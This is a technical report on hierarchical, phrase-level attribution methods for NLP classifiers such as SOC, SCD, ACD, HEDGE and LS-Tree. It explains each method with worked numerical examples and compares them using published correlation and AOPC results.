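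Long phrases often do not occur in the training data, so their neighbourhoods cannot always be collected from it. Jin and colleagues instead trained a language model, a network that predicts missing words from the words around them, on the classifier's training texts. It can generate plausible neighbours even for phrases missing from those texts.

### Sampling and occlusion

SOC (sampling and occlusion) estimates the average directly:

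1. Remove the N words next to the phrase.
2. Let the language model fill the gap, K times over.
3. Run the classifier twice on each resulting text, once with the phrase and once with padding (blank placeholder tokens) instead.
4. Average the K differences.

This example scores the word "bad" in the sentence "the ending is not bad" with N = 2 and K = 4, using invented logits.

| Words sampled for "is not" | Logit with "bad" | Logit with padding | Difference |
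|---|---|---|---|
| "was really" | −2.6 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| "looks pretty" | −1.9 | 0.7 | −2.6 |
| "is so" | −2.8 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| "is not" | 1.3 | −0.6 | 1.9 |

The SOC score is the average of the last column, −1.6. Ordinary occlusion uses only the real sentence, shown in the last row, and gives "bad" a score of +1.9. If SOC gives −0.4 to "not" and +1.4 to "not bad", the interaction is 1.4 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 3.4, and this time the sign is right.

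Joining words into a phrase usually changes the score less dramatically. A sample output in the instructions for the published code, *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models*, scores "best" at 0.829, "film" at 0.095 and "best film" at 0.806. The phrase's score is 0.118 lower than the sum of the scores for its two words.

SOC needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture, but it is slow. Jin and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise, and at that setting each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier and a tree with 39 nodes takes 1,560. Agreement with reference scores improved with more samples. It also improved with a wider neighbourhood, but those gains levelled off, which suggests that distant words seldom interact. Padding the neighbourhood instead of sampling it gave clearly worse results.

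### Sampling inside the network

SCD (sampling and contextual decomposition) keeps CD's division of every state into β and γ but takes the average at each non-linear function. The language model supplies K texts as before. The classifier runs on each of them, and the algorithm records the full input *h* to every function. During the decomposition, the phrase's new part is

β′ = average over the recorded *h* of [ σ(*h*) − σ(*h* − β) ],

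with tanh in place of σ where the network uses tanh. If β is 1 and the rest contributes −2, 0 and 2 in three sampled texts, the recorded inputs are −1, 1 and 3. Taking the phrase away lowers the tanh by 0.202, 0.762 and 0.031, so the phrase gets the average, 0.332, whichever of the three texts is the real one.

For the products in an LSTM, SCD averages (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) − γ₁γ₂. This keeps the products of the phrase's part and the rest's part in the phrase's score, at their average value, whereas CD puts them into γ. SOC does the same in effect, since the −1.6 for "bad" includes any strengthening of the word by "really" and "so". A context-independent score therefore still contains interactions with context, but they are typical interactions rather than those in the given sentence.

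When Jin and colleagues applied SCD to BERT, they did not decompose any softmax. BERT computes its attention weights with a softmax, so SCD does not separate the phrase's effect on those weights from the effect of the other words. Jin and colleagues also got better results for short phrases when they did not decompose the number by which BERT rescales its vectors at each layer.

### The correlations

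The table below shows the results of the word and phrase correlation tests that Jin and colleagues ran on SST. GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with Lundberg and Lee's approach, is additive, so a phrase gets the sum of its words' scores. Direct Feed runs the model on the phrase alone. "Corpus contexts" is Jin and colleagues' own formula with neighbourhoods taken from the training data instead of a language model.

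| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Direct Feed | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| CD | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.623 | 0.473 |
| ACD | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| Corpus contexts | 0.522 | 0.474 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.715 | 0.566 |
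| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.723 | 0.565 |

With BERT, SOC is clearly ahead on both tests, and CD has the lowest phrase correlation. But GradSHAP, which cannot represent interactions between words, does almost as well as SCD on phrases. So a high phrase correlation isn't good evidence that a method has captured how the model combines words. Most phrases in film reviews probably contain no reversal of sentiment, and for those, adding up the word scores is close enough.

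The LSTM results are weaker evidence. SOC's phrase correlation is 0.565, while Direct Feed gets 0.559 with a single run per phrase. On words, the corpus contexts do slightly better than either sampling method. The corpus contexts also score highest on Yelp, where the corpus is larger, with 0.729 for BERT and 0.909 for the LSTM. Direct Feed beats both SCD and SOC on the Yelp LSTM (0.791 against 0.779 and 0.768). On TACRED, which covers relations between entities, SCD and SOC both reach 0.798 with BERT, compared with 0.765 for occlusion and 0.005 for CD.

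The table's low ACD figures for the LSTM may understate what the method can do. Jin and colleagues describe ACD as computing the phrase's part alone at every activation function, but Singh and colleagues introduced that rule for ReLU and kept the older rules for LSTM layers.

Jin and colleagues also averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences in the SST test set, which gives some idea of how much context matters. CD's word correlation rose from 0.623 to 0.696 with the LSTM and from 0.233 to 0.364 with BERT, while SOC's rose only from 0.723 to 0.743 and from 0.627 to 0.628. This fits the claim that CD's scores vary with the sentence while SOC's mostly don't. With BERT, though, CD's averaged scores still have a much lower correlation than SOC's, so context is probably not the main reason CD does so badly there.

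Both reference scores ignore the surrounding sentence, as Arras and colleagues objected. This also biases the comparison towards a method that gives each phrase its usual score, even in a sentence where the model used the phrase in an unusual way.

### Feeding the phrase in alone

Direct Feed fully meets both demands and needs no language model. It also produced the scores for "not", "bad" and "not bad" in the two-word tree. Jin and colleagues implemented it in BERT by switching off attention to everything except the phrase and the special marker in front of the text.

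"Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution" objects that a classifier trained on whole sentences may behave strangely on fragments. It demonstrates this with an LSTM trained on the usual sentences and also on isolated words with reversed labels. This LSTM classifies "fascinating" as negative alone and positive in a review. It classified sentences as accurately as the original LSTM. Direct Feed's correlation fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

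A classifier like this has to be trained deliberately, so the experiment shows what can go wrong with Direct Feed but not how often it does. The ordinary LSTM evidently handled fragments well enough. SOC has a milder version of the same problem, because a sentence with a long stretch of padding is also an unusual input. Jin and colleagues tried filling the phrase's place with words from the language model instead of padding, and found no evidence that this helped.

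Later results are more favorable to scoring phrases in isolation. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) replace every word outside the phrase with a neutral "_" token, run the model, and subtract its output on a text made up entirely of "_" tokens. This is part of their Archipelago framework. For BERT on SST, its phrase correlation was 0.836, compared with 0.794 for SOC and 0.742 for SCD. On words, the figures were 0.809, 0.768 and 0.709. These correlations cover only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, so they can't be compared with those of Jin and colleagues, but Tsang and colleagues report similar results at other cut-offs. It seems that a phrase can be isolated in BERT without sampling, provided that neutral tokens replace the other words. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting regions in images, still uses Archipelago as a baseline.

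The Archipelago experiments also show why a phrase's score must be kept separate from the interaction between its words. Suppose that "bad" scores −2, "awful" −2.5 and the two together −3, because the model is already almost certain. Subtracting the two word scores from the pair's score gives an interaction of −3 + 2 + 2.5 = +1.5, although the pair is unfavourable. Tsang and colleagues tested the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, which reports the interaction as the pair's score, and found a correlation of only 0.286 with the human phrase labels.

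### What can an average tell about one sentence?

An average over contexts describes the model's general behaviour, while the tree is supposed to explain one prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence turns hierarchical explanation into a "global explanation problem", one about the model's average behaviour. They argue that global scores can still explain a single prediction once a tree organises them.

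The reply is partly right. The top node contains the whole text and has no surrounding words to sample, so its score depends only on this sentence. Each phrase lower in the hierarchy contains some of the sentence's real words, and as the phrase grows, real words replace the sampled ones around it. If "bad" usually counts against a film but counts in its favour here, the reversal appears at the node where "bad" joins "not". In an example with BERT, SOC scored "a breath of fresh air" as favourable inside a sentence that the model classified as negative. In another example, SOC and SCD showed the contrast around a "but", while CD and GradSHAP did not.

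Two kinds of information still get lost. When the word that changes a phrase's effect is far from it, the tree shows the change only at the node that contains both, combined with every other interaction that arises there. Averaging also hides disagreement between contexts. In the worked example, −1.6 is the mean of three strongly negative differences and one strongly positive one. If the language model had produced "is not" twice and left out "looks pretty", the score would have been about −0.5, and the word would have looked nearly neutral. Reporting the spread of the differences would take almost no extra computation, since SOC already computes them all.

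An average is well suited, however, to describing a model as a whole. Jin and colleagues used their scores to extract phrases that act as rules for a classifier. In TACRED, "chief engineer of the [organization]" indicated a top member of an organisation, and "a [number] man" indicated a person's age. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) averaged SOC scores over a test set to list the words that BERT relied on most to detect hate speech, and researchers later also used SOC in training.

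### Checking whether an interaction holds everywhere

*Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called Mahé a year before SOC. Mahé tests whether a model's interactions are independent of context instead of requiring its scores to be. It first looks for interactions in one text, then checks whether they behave the same way in others.

In its first stage, Mahé extends LIME. It runs the model on thousands of altered copies of a text and fits LIME's linear model to the outputs. It also trains a small neural network on the same copies to find which words interact. Words that feed strongly into the same unit form a candidate group. Mahé then freezes the linear word scores and adds a non-linear term for each group, one at a time, to capture what the word scores miss.

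For "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the linear model accounted for 62% of the variation in an LSTM's output. Adding a term for "not" and "bad" raised this to 75%, and a further term for "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 92%. The gain in fit directly measures how much the word scores missed by leaving out these interactions, which was 30% of the variation for this sentence.

In the second stage, Tsang and colleagues call an interaction context-free if it passes two tests. It must have the same sign in every text where Mahé detects it, and retraining the model to reverse the sign in one text must also reverse it in all the others. The second test guards against coincidence, because if retraining on one text changes the interaction in the rest, the model presumably represents it in one place.

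They tried this on an LSTM with film reviews from SST and IMDB. "Not" and "good" had a negative interaction in 96.7% of 213 sentences, even though other words often stood between them. "Not" and "miss" had a positive interaction in 97.7% of 133 sentences. The LSTM had also learned a positive interaction between "too" and "bad" and between "only" and "worse", almost regardless of the sentence, which looks like a mistake. Retraining the model to reverse such an interaction in one sentence largely corrected it in others, but reduced test accuracy by 1.5% on average.

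A context-free interaction in this sense is weaker than a context-independent score, because Mahé checks only the sign of the interaction, and its size may vary from one sentence to another. A positive interaction between "not" and "bad" also doesn't make a sentence positive, as the example of the bland film shows. But the test can reveal an unstable interaction, whereas SOC would average over the instability and return a single number.

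Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that Mahé's small network is not guaranteed to find the right groups, and that they had to search exhaustively for context-free interactions. Two of them, Tsang and Liu, raised another objection in the Archipelago paper, written with Rambhatla. When Mahé's groups overlap, as "not, bad" and "not, bad, bland" do, many different divisions of credit between the groups fit the model's outputs equally well. Archipelago therefore merges overlapping groups before it scores them.

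## How does a method decide which words to group?

CD, SCD and SOC all score a phrase that somebody has already picked. To build a tree, an algorithm also has to pick the phrases, and even a sentence of 20 words offers a great many choices:

- 210 unbroken stretches of words, or spans
- 1,048,575 groups of words, if a group may skip words
- about 1.77 billion different trees that split in two at every node

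CD needs only one run for each of the 210 span scores, but nobody can take in 210 scores at once, and a plain list would not show which phrases belong together. Singh and colleagues therefore wanted a small set of groups that still contains the important interactions. Computing time also matters for longer texts. A Yelp review of average length (160 words) has 12,880 spans, and SOC at its usual setting would need over half a million classifier runs to score them all.

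The algorithms below are greedy. At each step they make the join or cut that looks best and never undo it, so they can miss a better tree that starts with a step that looks worse.

An example with an invented sentiment model shows how grouping methods work. The model classifies the text "not bad fun" as positive, and the logit here is its score for "positive" minus its score for "negative".

| Words present | Probability of "positive" | Logit |
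|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.15 | −1.7 |
| "fun" | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| "not bad" | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| "bad fun" | 0.30 | −0.8 |
| "not bad fun" | 0.85 | 1.7 |

### Growing phrases one word at a time

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the method of Singh and colleagues, builds a tree from the bottom up:

1. Compute the CD score of every single word and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
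2. Take the groups at the top of the queue and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word, on the left or the right, to form candidates.
4. Put the candidates in the queue, ranked by their gain. The gain is the candidate's CD score minus the score of the group it extends.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the process has taken in all the words.

A setting called *k* controls how many groups the method removes from the queue at once. Singh and colleagues set it to 90 for text, and their pseudocode uses it as a percentile, so each round removes roughly the top tenth of the queue.

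For "not bad fun", with the logits in the table used in place of CD scores and one group leaving the queue at a time, "fun" leaves first, with a score of 1.4. Extending it to "bad fun" changes the score by −0.8 − 1.4 = −2.2, so "bad fun" goes to the bottom of the queue. "Not" leaves next, with −0.4, and extending it to "not bad" raises the score by 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5, which puts "not bad" at the top. "Not bad" then enters the tree, and extending it to the whole text raises the score by another 0.6. The algorithm has kept the negation together and has never added "bad fun" to the tree.

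Singh and colleagues call the gain an interaction score, but it subtracts only the original phrase's score, not the added word's. For "not bad", the gain is 1.5 if the algorithm starts from "not" and 2.8 if it starts from "bad", while the interaction as defined earlier is 1.1 + 0.4 + 1.7 = 3.2 either way. The difference matters most in a model that only adds up word scores, where extending "film" to "superb film" produces a large gain but no interaction. ACD will therefore tend to extend phrases towards words with strong scores, whether or not those words interact with the phrase.

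The five steps don't depend on how CD works. Singh and colleagues point out that the clustering can use any score for groups of features, and so can explain any predictive model. Their package, *Hierarchical neural-net interpretations (ACD)* on PyPI, lets users replace CD with occlusion or with "build-up" scores, which come from showing the model only the group. With CD, the package handles many common layers, but some networks need a custom function. Jin and colleagues used the same clustering with SCD scores to find classification rules in TACRED without scoring every phrase in a sentence.

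The choice of score changes the tree. Singh and colleagues slightly altered images of handwritten digits, using five techniques for fooling a network, and compared the order in which pixels joined the hierarchy before and after the alteration. The correlation between the two orders was 0.59 to 0.76 with CD scores, depending on the technique, but only 0.13 to 0.26 with occlusion scores. The experiment did not include text, and a stable tree can still be wrong, but the results are a reason not to treat the scores as interchangeable.

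### Cutting the text from the top

HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in the opposite direction, starting with the whole text as one span. It scores the interaction between the two sides of every possible cut and cuts where the score is lowest. It then compares every possible cut in both pieces, makes the lowest-scoring one, and continues until only single words remain, which takes *n* − 1 cuts for a text of *n* words.

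For two neighbouring spans *a* and *b*, and a set S of other spans that are also present, the interaction is the familiar four-term difference:

γ(S) = f(S, *a*, *b*) − f(S, *a*) − f(S, *b*) + f(S).

Here f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Padding tokens replace every word outside the listed spans. Since the interaction may depend on what else is present, HEDGE averages it over different sets S:

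φ(*a*, *b*) = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! · γ(S),

where M is the number of spans under consideration, including *a* and *b*. This average is the Shapley interaction index. The weights add up to 1 and give each possible size of S the same total weight. It is the counterpart of the Shapley value for pairs: it averages the interaction of two players, where the Shapley value averages the effect of one.

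The full index takes a lot of computation because it covers every set of spans that excludes *a* and *b*. With 20 spans, there are 262,144 such sets. Chen and colleagues assume that phrases interact mostly with their neighbours, so they keep only *m* neighbouring spans and set *m* = 2. If these are the spans on either side, four sets remain. The empty set and the set with both neighbours each get a weight of 1/3, and each neighbour alone gets 1/6.

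At the first cut there are no other spans, so the index is just the four-term difference. "Not bad fun" offers two places to cut:

- after "not": 0.85 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.65
- after "bad": 0.85 − 0.75 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.20

HEDGE cuts where the value is lower, after "bad", so "not bad" stays together. The only cut left is between "not" and "bad", and "fun" is now a neighbour. Without "fun", the interaction is 0.75 − 0.40 − 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.70. With "fun", the calculation needs one more output, for "not" and "fun" with padding between them. If that output is 0.35, the interaction is 0.85 − 0.35 − 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.00. The index is the average of the two interactions, 0.85.

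In this example, ACD and HEDGE produce the same tree, but HEDGE needs more computation. For a 20-word text, HEDGE evaluates 190 cuts in total. With two neighbours, each evaluation uses up to 16 model outputs, though a program can reuse many of them.

### Weakest or most negative?

Chen and colleagues describe HEDGE as cutting at the weakest interaction, but their formula minimises the signed value of φ, so a strongly negative interaction is cut before one near zero.

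The effect is easiest to see at the first cut. The whole text and the empty text contribute the same amount to every candidate, so the cut with the lowest φ is the one whose two sides have the highest combined probability. The rule therefore favors two pieces that each support the prediction on their own. In "not bad fun", this cut also happens to have the weakest interaction, with an absolute value of 0.20 compared with 0.65 for the other cut.

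The two rules can disagree when a negation works against the prediction. For example, a model might give the text "not funny, superb" a 0.60 probability of being positive, with probabilities of 0.40 for "not", 0.97 for "funny, superb", 0.10 for "not funny", 0.95 for "superb" and 0.50 for the empty text. The cut after "not" scores 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.97 + 0.50 = −0.27. The cut after "funny" scores 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.95 + 0.50 = 0.05. By strength, the cut after "funny" is clearly better, but the formula selects the one that scores −0.27, which separates "not" from "funny". The phrase "not funny" then never appears in the tree, although it is what a reader would most want to see there.

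HEDGE works on probabilities, so it can also assign a negative interaction to words that don't interact in the model's logits. Suppose two favourable words each raise the logit by 2 and the model just adds these effects. Their interaction in logits is zero. In probabilities it is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, because the first word already raises the probability to 0.88 and the second can add little more. The signed rule would cut between these two words before it cut between two words whose interaction is zero.

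Other researchers use the absolute value of the interaction. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) defines the interaction within a group as the Shapley value of the group, treated as a single player, minus the Shapley values that its words get when the other members of the group are absent. For two words, this is the Shapley interaction index. Zhang and colleagues read its size as the strength of the interaction and its sign as the kind. A positive sign means that the words cooperate, as "green" and "hand" do in "he is a green hand", where together they mean a novice, and a negative sign means that they work against each other. Both kinds are therefore a reason to keep words together, as they are under the measure of Ju and colleagues, which adds up two absolute changes.

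The missing absolute value may be only a slip in the formula. Without checking which rule the published code, UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, follows, users can't conclude much from where the tree separates a negation. ACD as printed has a similar problem because its gains are also signed. A word that turns a phrase against the class under study gives a negative gain, which puts that candidate at the bottom of the queue.

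### The importance score

The interaction index only determines the shape of HEDGE's tree. The number at each node comes from a separate and much simpler formula. For a span *s*, it is

ψ(*s*) = f(predicted class, given *s*) − highest f of any other class, given *s*.

With two classes, this score is the probability of the predicted class minus the probability of the other class. The whole text "not bad fun" gets 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, "not bad" gets 0.50 and "fun" gets 0.60. "Not" gets −0.20 and "bad" gets −0.70, so the tree shows two unfavourable words combining into a favourable phrase.

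The formula does not subtract the model's output for an empty text. This makes no difference in the example, because the model gives an empty text 0.50, which is a margin of zero. But if a model leaned towards "positive" and gave an empty text 0.70, a word with no effect on the output would score about 0.40. The words would still rank in the same order, but the sign of a score would no longer show which way the word pushes the output. Archipelago, described earlier, avoids this by subtracting the output for a text of neutral tokens.

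Chen and colleagues tested the scores with AOPC, removing the top 20% of words. For IMDB, they used 2,000 randomly chosen reviews. SampleShapley estimates Shapley values from randomly sampled word orders.

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
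| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| CD | 0.384 | – | – | 0.495 | – | – |

HEDGE comes first in every column. On SST it leads the next best method by only 0.007 to 0.015, but it needs little computation. It scores a word with one run of the model, and Chen and colleagues say SampleShapley takes 200 times as much computation. When they removed a smaller share of the words, leave-one-out sometimes did better than HEDGE. They suspect this is because leave-one-out picks words by how much the probability falls when a word is removed, which is also what AOPC measures.

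These figures support HEDGE's importance score, but not its way of grouping words. The test uses only the single words at the bottom of the tree, and a word's ψ does not depend on where the cuts fell, so any other tree over the same text, even a random one, would produce the same AOPC. Chen and colleagues offer a separate cohesion test, a human study and examples as evidence for the grouping.

### Does the table hold up elsewhere?

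Ju and colleagues later ran their own comparison with BERT, and the results look quite different. They removed whole groups in order of score, so that the tree could affect the outcome, and skipped any group with more words than were left to remove. In the figures below, deletion removes 20% of the words, and padding replaces them with blank tokens instead.

| Method | SST-2, deletion | SST-2, padding | MNLI, deletion | MNLI, padding |
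|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.558 | 0.566 | 0.789 | 0.793 |
| HEDGE | 0.441 | 0.467 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.682 | 0.658 |
| ACD | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.611 | 0.614 |

HEDGE still does slightly better than leave-one-out here, but it did slightly worse when Ju and colleagues removed only 10% of the words from SST-2. LIME does far better than both. Ju and colleagues gave it 2,000 altered copies of each text, and it reached 0.558. Chen and colleagues had concluded from its score of 0.134 on SST that LIME is not fully capable of explaining BERT, but that low score was probably due more to how LIME was set up.

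Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, tested HEDGE on BERT with Rotten Tomatoes, the collection of film reviews behind SST. They obtained an AOPC of only 0.134 at 20% deletion, whereas the other two groups reported 0.479 and 0.441 for the same method on much the same kind of sentence. The models, test sentences and details of the removal differ, so it is unsafe to compare AOPC values across papers, even when the deletion percentage is the same.

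### Is HEDGE feeding phrases in alone?

HEDGE's score, ψ, is in effect the Direct Feed baseline from the previous section, except that it outputs a margin between classes. The objection to scoring fragments should therefore also apply to HEDGE. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Direct Feed had the lowest word correlation with BERT on SST.

Yet HEDGE had the highest AOPC on BERT in the paper that introduced it. The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues compared scores with what a word generally contributes, while AOPC measures how well scores identify the words that matter to one prediction. Implementation may also explain some of the gap. Jin and colleagues switched off BERT's attention to the other words, whereas HEDGE is usually run with padding tokens in their place, and Archipelago's good results with neutral tokens suggest that such details matter a lot.

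HEDGE's interaction index, like its importance score, relies on the model's outputs for mostly empty texts. The first cut of a long review depends on how the model rates each side alone, and later cuts depend on how it rates a few short spans surrounded by padding. If the model handles such inputs badly, HEDGE will score the nodes wrongly and may also choose the wrong nodes. CD avoids this problem because it runs the model only on the real text.

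### Top-down or bottom-up?

A bottom-up method could also use the interaction index, repeatedly joining the two neighbouring spans with the highest score. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that it did worse than the top-down method. In the example they show, only the top layer of the bottom-up tree joined two words that obviously interact, while the top-down tree had them in one phrase at an intermediate level.

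Their explanation is that the bottom layer contains more spans than the top, which causes larger errors in the interaction scores, and these errors accumulate as the spans merge. The restriction to neighbours makes this plausible. When a 20-word text is still in 20 pieces, an index with two neighbours uses 4 words and pads out the other 16. At the first top-down cut, the two sides cover the whole text, so the index is exact. A top-down method therefore makes its most important cuts with the most information, and the rough estimates come later, when it is dividing short phrases and mistakes do less damage.

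However, a top-down method measures the interaction between two halves of a review as a single number that sums many smaller interactions, so a positive one may cancel a negative one. If the first cut falls between a negation and the word it negates, no later step can reunite them. A bottom-up method can examine such a pair directly at the start. One illustrated sentence is also weak evidence for a general preference, and the comparison concerns HEDGE's particular index with its neighbour restriction.

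Bottom-up methods have since done well. Zhang and colleagues merge adjacent spans that interact strongly, and they also try to measure what the tree leaves out. Suppose the algorithm is about to merge *a* and *b*. The "density of modeled interactions" is the strength of the interaction between *a* and *b*, divided by the sum of that strength, the strengths of their interactions with their outer neighbours, and the sizes of their own two contributions. The "density of unmodeled interactions" has the same denominator, but only the interactions with the outer neighbours in the numerator. If *a* and *b* interact with strength 3, interact with their neighbours with a total strength of 0.5, and contribute 1 and 0.5 themselves, the densities are 0.6 and 0.1. A high density of unmodeled interactions would be a sign that the merge has broken other connections. Both densities are approximations because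 they ignore interactions between non-adjacent spans.

Ju and colleagues also work bottom-up and report better AOPC than the top-down HEDGE on both of their datasets. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of direction, because their method uses different scores and can join words that are not neighbours. HEDGE was slower in practice on Yelp reviews, where Chen, Li and colleagues measured an average of 70 seconds to build one HEDGE tree, compared with about 2 seconds for their own bottom-up algorithm and 16 and 20 seconds for the two versions of Ju and colleagues' method.

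Ju and colleagues isolated the effect of grouping by keeping leave-one-out as the underlying score and changing only how groups form. Joining the adjacent groups with the strongest interaction gave a higher AOPC than using no groups, on both SST-2 and MNLI. Joining groups at random helped slightly on SST-2 and hardly at all on MNLI. They suggest that a random group has a fair chance of containing a meaningful combination of words in SST-2's short film-review sentences, but a much smaller chance in MNLI's longer inputs.

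## Should the groups follow grammar, and may they skip words?

ACD and HEDGE build their trees from the model's outputs, and every group in those trees is an unbroken stretch of text. Some researchers take the groups from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar, and use the model only to score them. Others form groups from the model's outputs but allow a group to skip words, so that "not" can join a word at the far end of the sentence.

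### Chunks and clauses in a recurrent network

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, introduced REAT, a scoring method for the LSTM and for the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative with one state vector *h* instead of two. Both networks keep a fraction α of the old state at each word and add something new. In a GRU, α is simply one of the gates. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate it from the forget and output gates. In a text of *n* words, the phrase from word *i* to word *j* gets the score

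W[(hⱼ − αᵢ ⊙ … ⊙ αⱼ ⊙ hᵢ₋₁) ⊙ αⱼ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ αₙ].

The term in round brackets is what the state gained during the phrase, and the factors after it reduce that gain to account for what the network later forgot. One run of the network gives all these numbers, whereas CD needs a new run for each phrase.

Suppose a GRU with a one-number state reads "not bad fun". The state starts at 0 and moves to −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the network keeps 50% of the old state at "bad" and 60% at "fun". If W is 1, the scores are:

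- "not": −0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.06
- "bad": (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.24
- "fun": 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32
- "not bad": 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

In REAT, every phrase's score is exactly the sum of its word scores, because the states in between cancel out in the sum. Subtracting the word scores from the phrase's score therefore always leaves zero and can never show an interaction. The effect of "not" is already included in the favourable score for "bad", as it was in cell decomposition, which REAT closely resembles.

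REAT adds a way of choosing the phrases. Du and colleagues tag each word with its part of speech and use two search patterns to cut the sentence into noun chunks and verb chunks, such as "the movie", "does n't serve up" and "lots of laughs". They then explain the prediction at the level of words, chunks and, in longer sentences, clauses. In one example, a reviewer concedes that a film's story may be new but complains that the film is short of laughs, and an LSTM labelled the review negative with 99.46% confidence. The word "does" counted against that label, but the chunk "does n't serve up" counted strongly for it. At the clause level, nearly all the support came from the second clause.

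REAT's clause scores were tested on 142 SST texts with two parts joined by "but", by deleting the higher-scoring part and measuring how far the probability fell. The average fall for the LSTM was 0.318 with REAT and 0.253 with integrated gradients, the next best method. For the GRU, REAT beat gradient times input by only 0.311 to 0.301. The test compared REAT only with summed scores from word-level methods and with a cruder version of itself, so it does not show how REAT compares with CD or occlusion.

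### Fitting word scores to a parse tree

Chen and Jordan's *LS-Tree* (2019) uses a full parse tree. It runs the model once for each node, replacing all words outside that node with padding, and subtracts the model's output on an empty text. It then uses least squares (the "LS" in the name) to find one number per word, so that the numbers inside each node add up as nearly as possible to that node's output. LIME makes a similar fit to random subsets of the words, while LS-Tree uses only combinations that a reader would recognise as phrases.

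In the two-word model from the start of the report, the tree has three nodes: "not" with −0.5, "bad" with −2 and "not bad" with +1.5. The best fit gives 0.83 to "not" and −0.67 to "bad", which is off by 1.33 at each node.

The misfit is useful because it comes from the interaction. To score the interaction at a node, Chen and Jordan compare the fit with and without that node, leaving out all the nodes above it both times because those contain the same words. Without the top node, the word scores are −0.5 and −2. Adding it raises each by 1.33, so the signed interaction score is 2.67. This is smaller than the true interaction of 4.0 because the fit only partly adjusts to the new node, but it has the right sign. For a model that only adds up words, the score is zero at every node above the single words.

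If the fit covered every possible subset of the words, it would yield the Banzhaf value from game theory. This relative of the Shapley value averages a word's effect over all subsets with equal weight. Chen and Jordan prove that LS-Tree is the only extension of the Banzhaf value to a limited set of phrases that satisfies a consistency condition. Under this condition, adding a phrase must leave the scores unchanged if the model's output for that phrase equals the sum of its words' scores.

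A 20-word sentence needs at most 39 runs of the model, one per node. The tree is the same for every model, so one can compare models node by node. On SST, the average correlation between a model's word scores and the weights of a linear model was 0.465 for BERT, 0.580 for an LSTM and 0.591 for a CNN, so BERT was the furthest from adding up words. But a sentence can have a high correlation and still contain an important interaction. For BERT on "Funny but perilously slight", the correlation was 0.938, yet the strongest signed interaction was at the node that joins "funny" to "but perilously slight".

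Chen and Jordan also looked at three Yelp reviews containing "while". In the one where the word meant "whereas", BERT's interaction score at the node above it was 2.17 times that of an average node. In the two where it referred to time, the scores were 0.06 and 0.08 times the average. Three reviews are very few, but the result suggests that BERT treats the two meanings differently and that the parser's nodes are a reasonable place to look for the difference.

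The interaction scores may also help detect overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. Chen and Jordan found that once a model has overfitted, the scores vary more on test texts than on training texts. They propose a statistical test for this difference to decide when to stop training. The test needs no labelled data.

### Sharing credit among groups, then within them

The Owen value also takes groups into account. It is a Shapley value computed only from the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. The example "not bad fun" from the previous section shows how it differs from the ordinary Shapley value. The logits are the same as in that section, and the logit for "not" and "fun" without "bad" is −0.6. Each row below shows how much each word changes the logit when it arrives.

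| Order of arrival | "not" | "bad" | "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, fun | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| bad, not, fun | 2.8 | −1.7 | 0.6 |
| fun, not, bad | −2.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| fun, bad, not | 2.5 | −2.2 | 1.4 |
| not, fun, bad | −0.4 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| bad, fun, not | 2.5 | −1.7 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value** (all six orders) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| **Owen value** (first four orders) | 0.73 | −0.03 | 1.00 |

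Treating "not bad" as a group excludes the last two orders, because they add "fun" between the group's two words. "Fun" now gets 1.00, since its score is no longer lowered by orders that add it when only half of the negation is present. The group gets 0.70, the same as it would as a single player alongside "fun", and its two words divide that amount.

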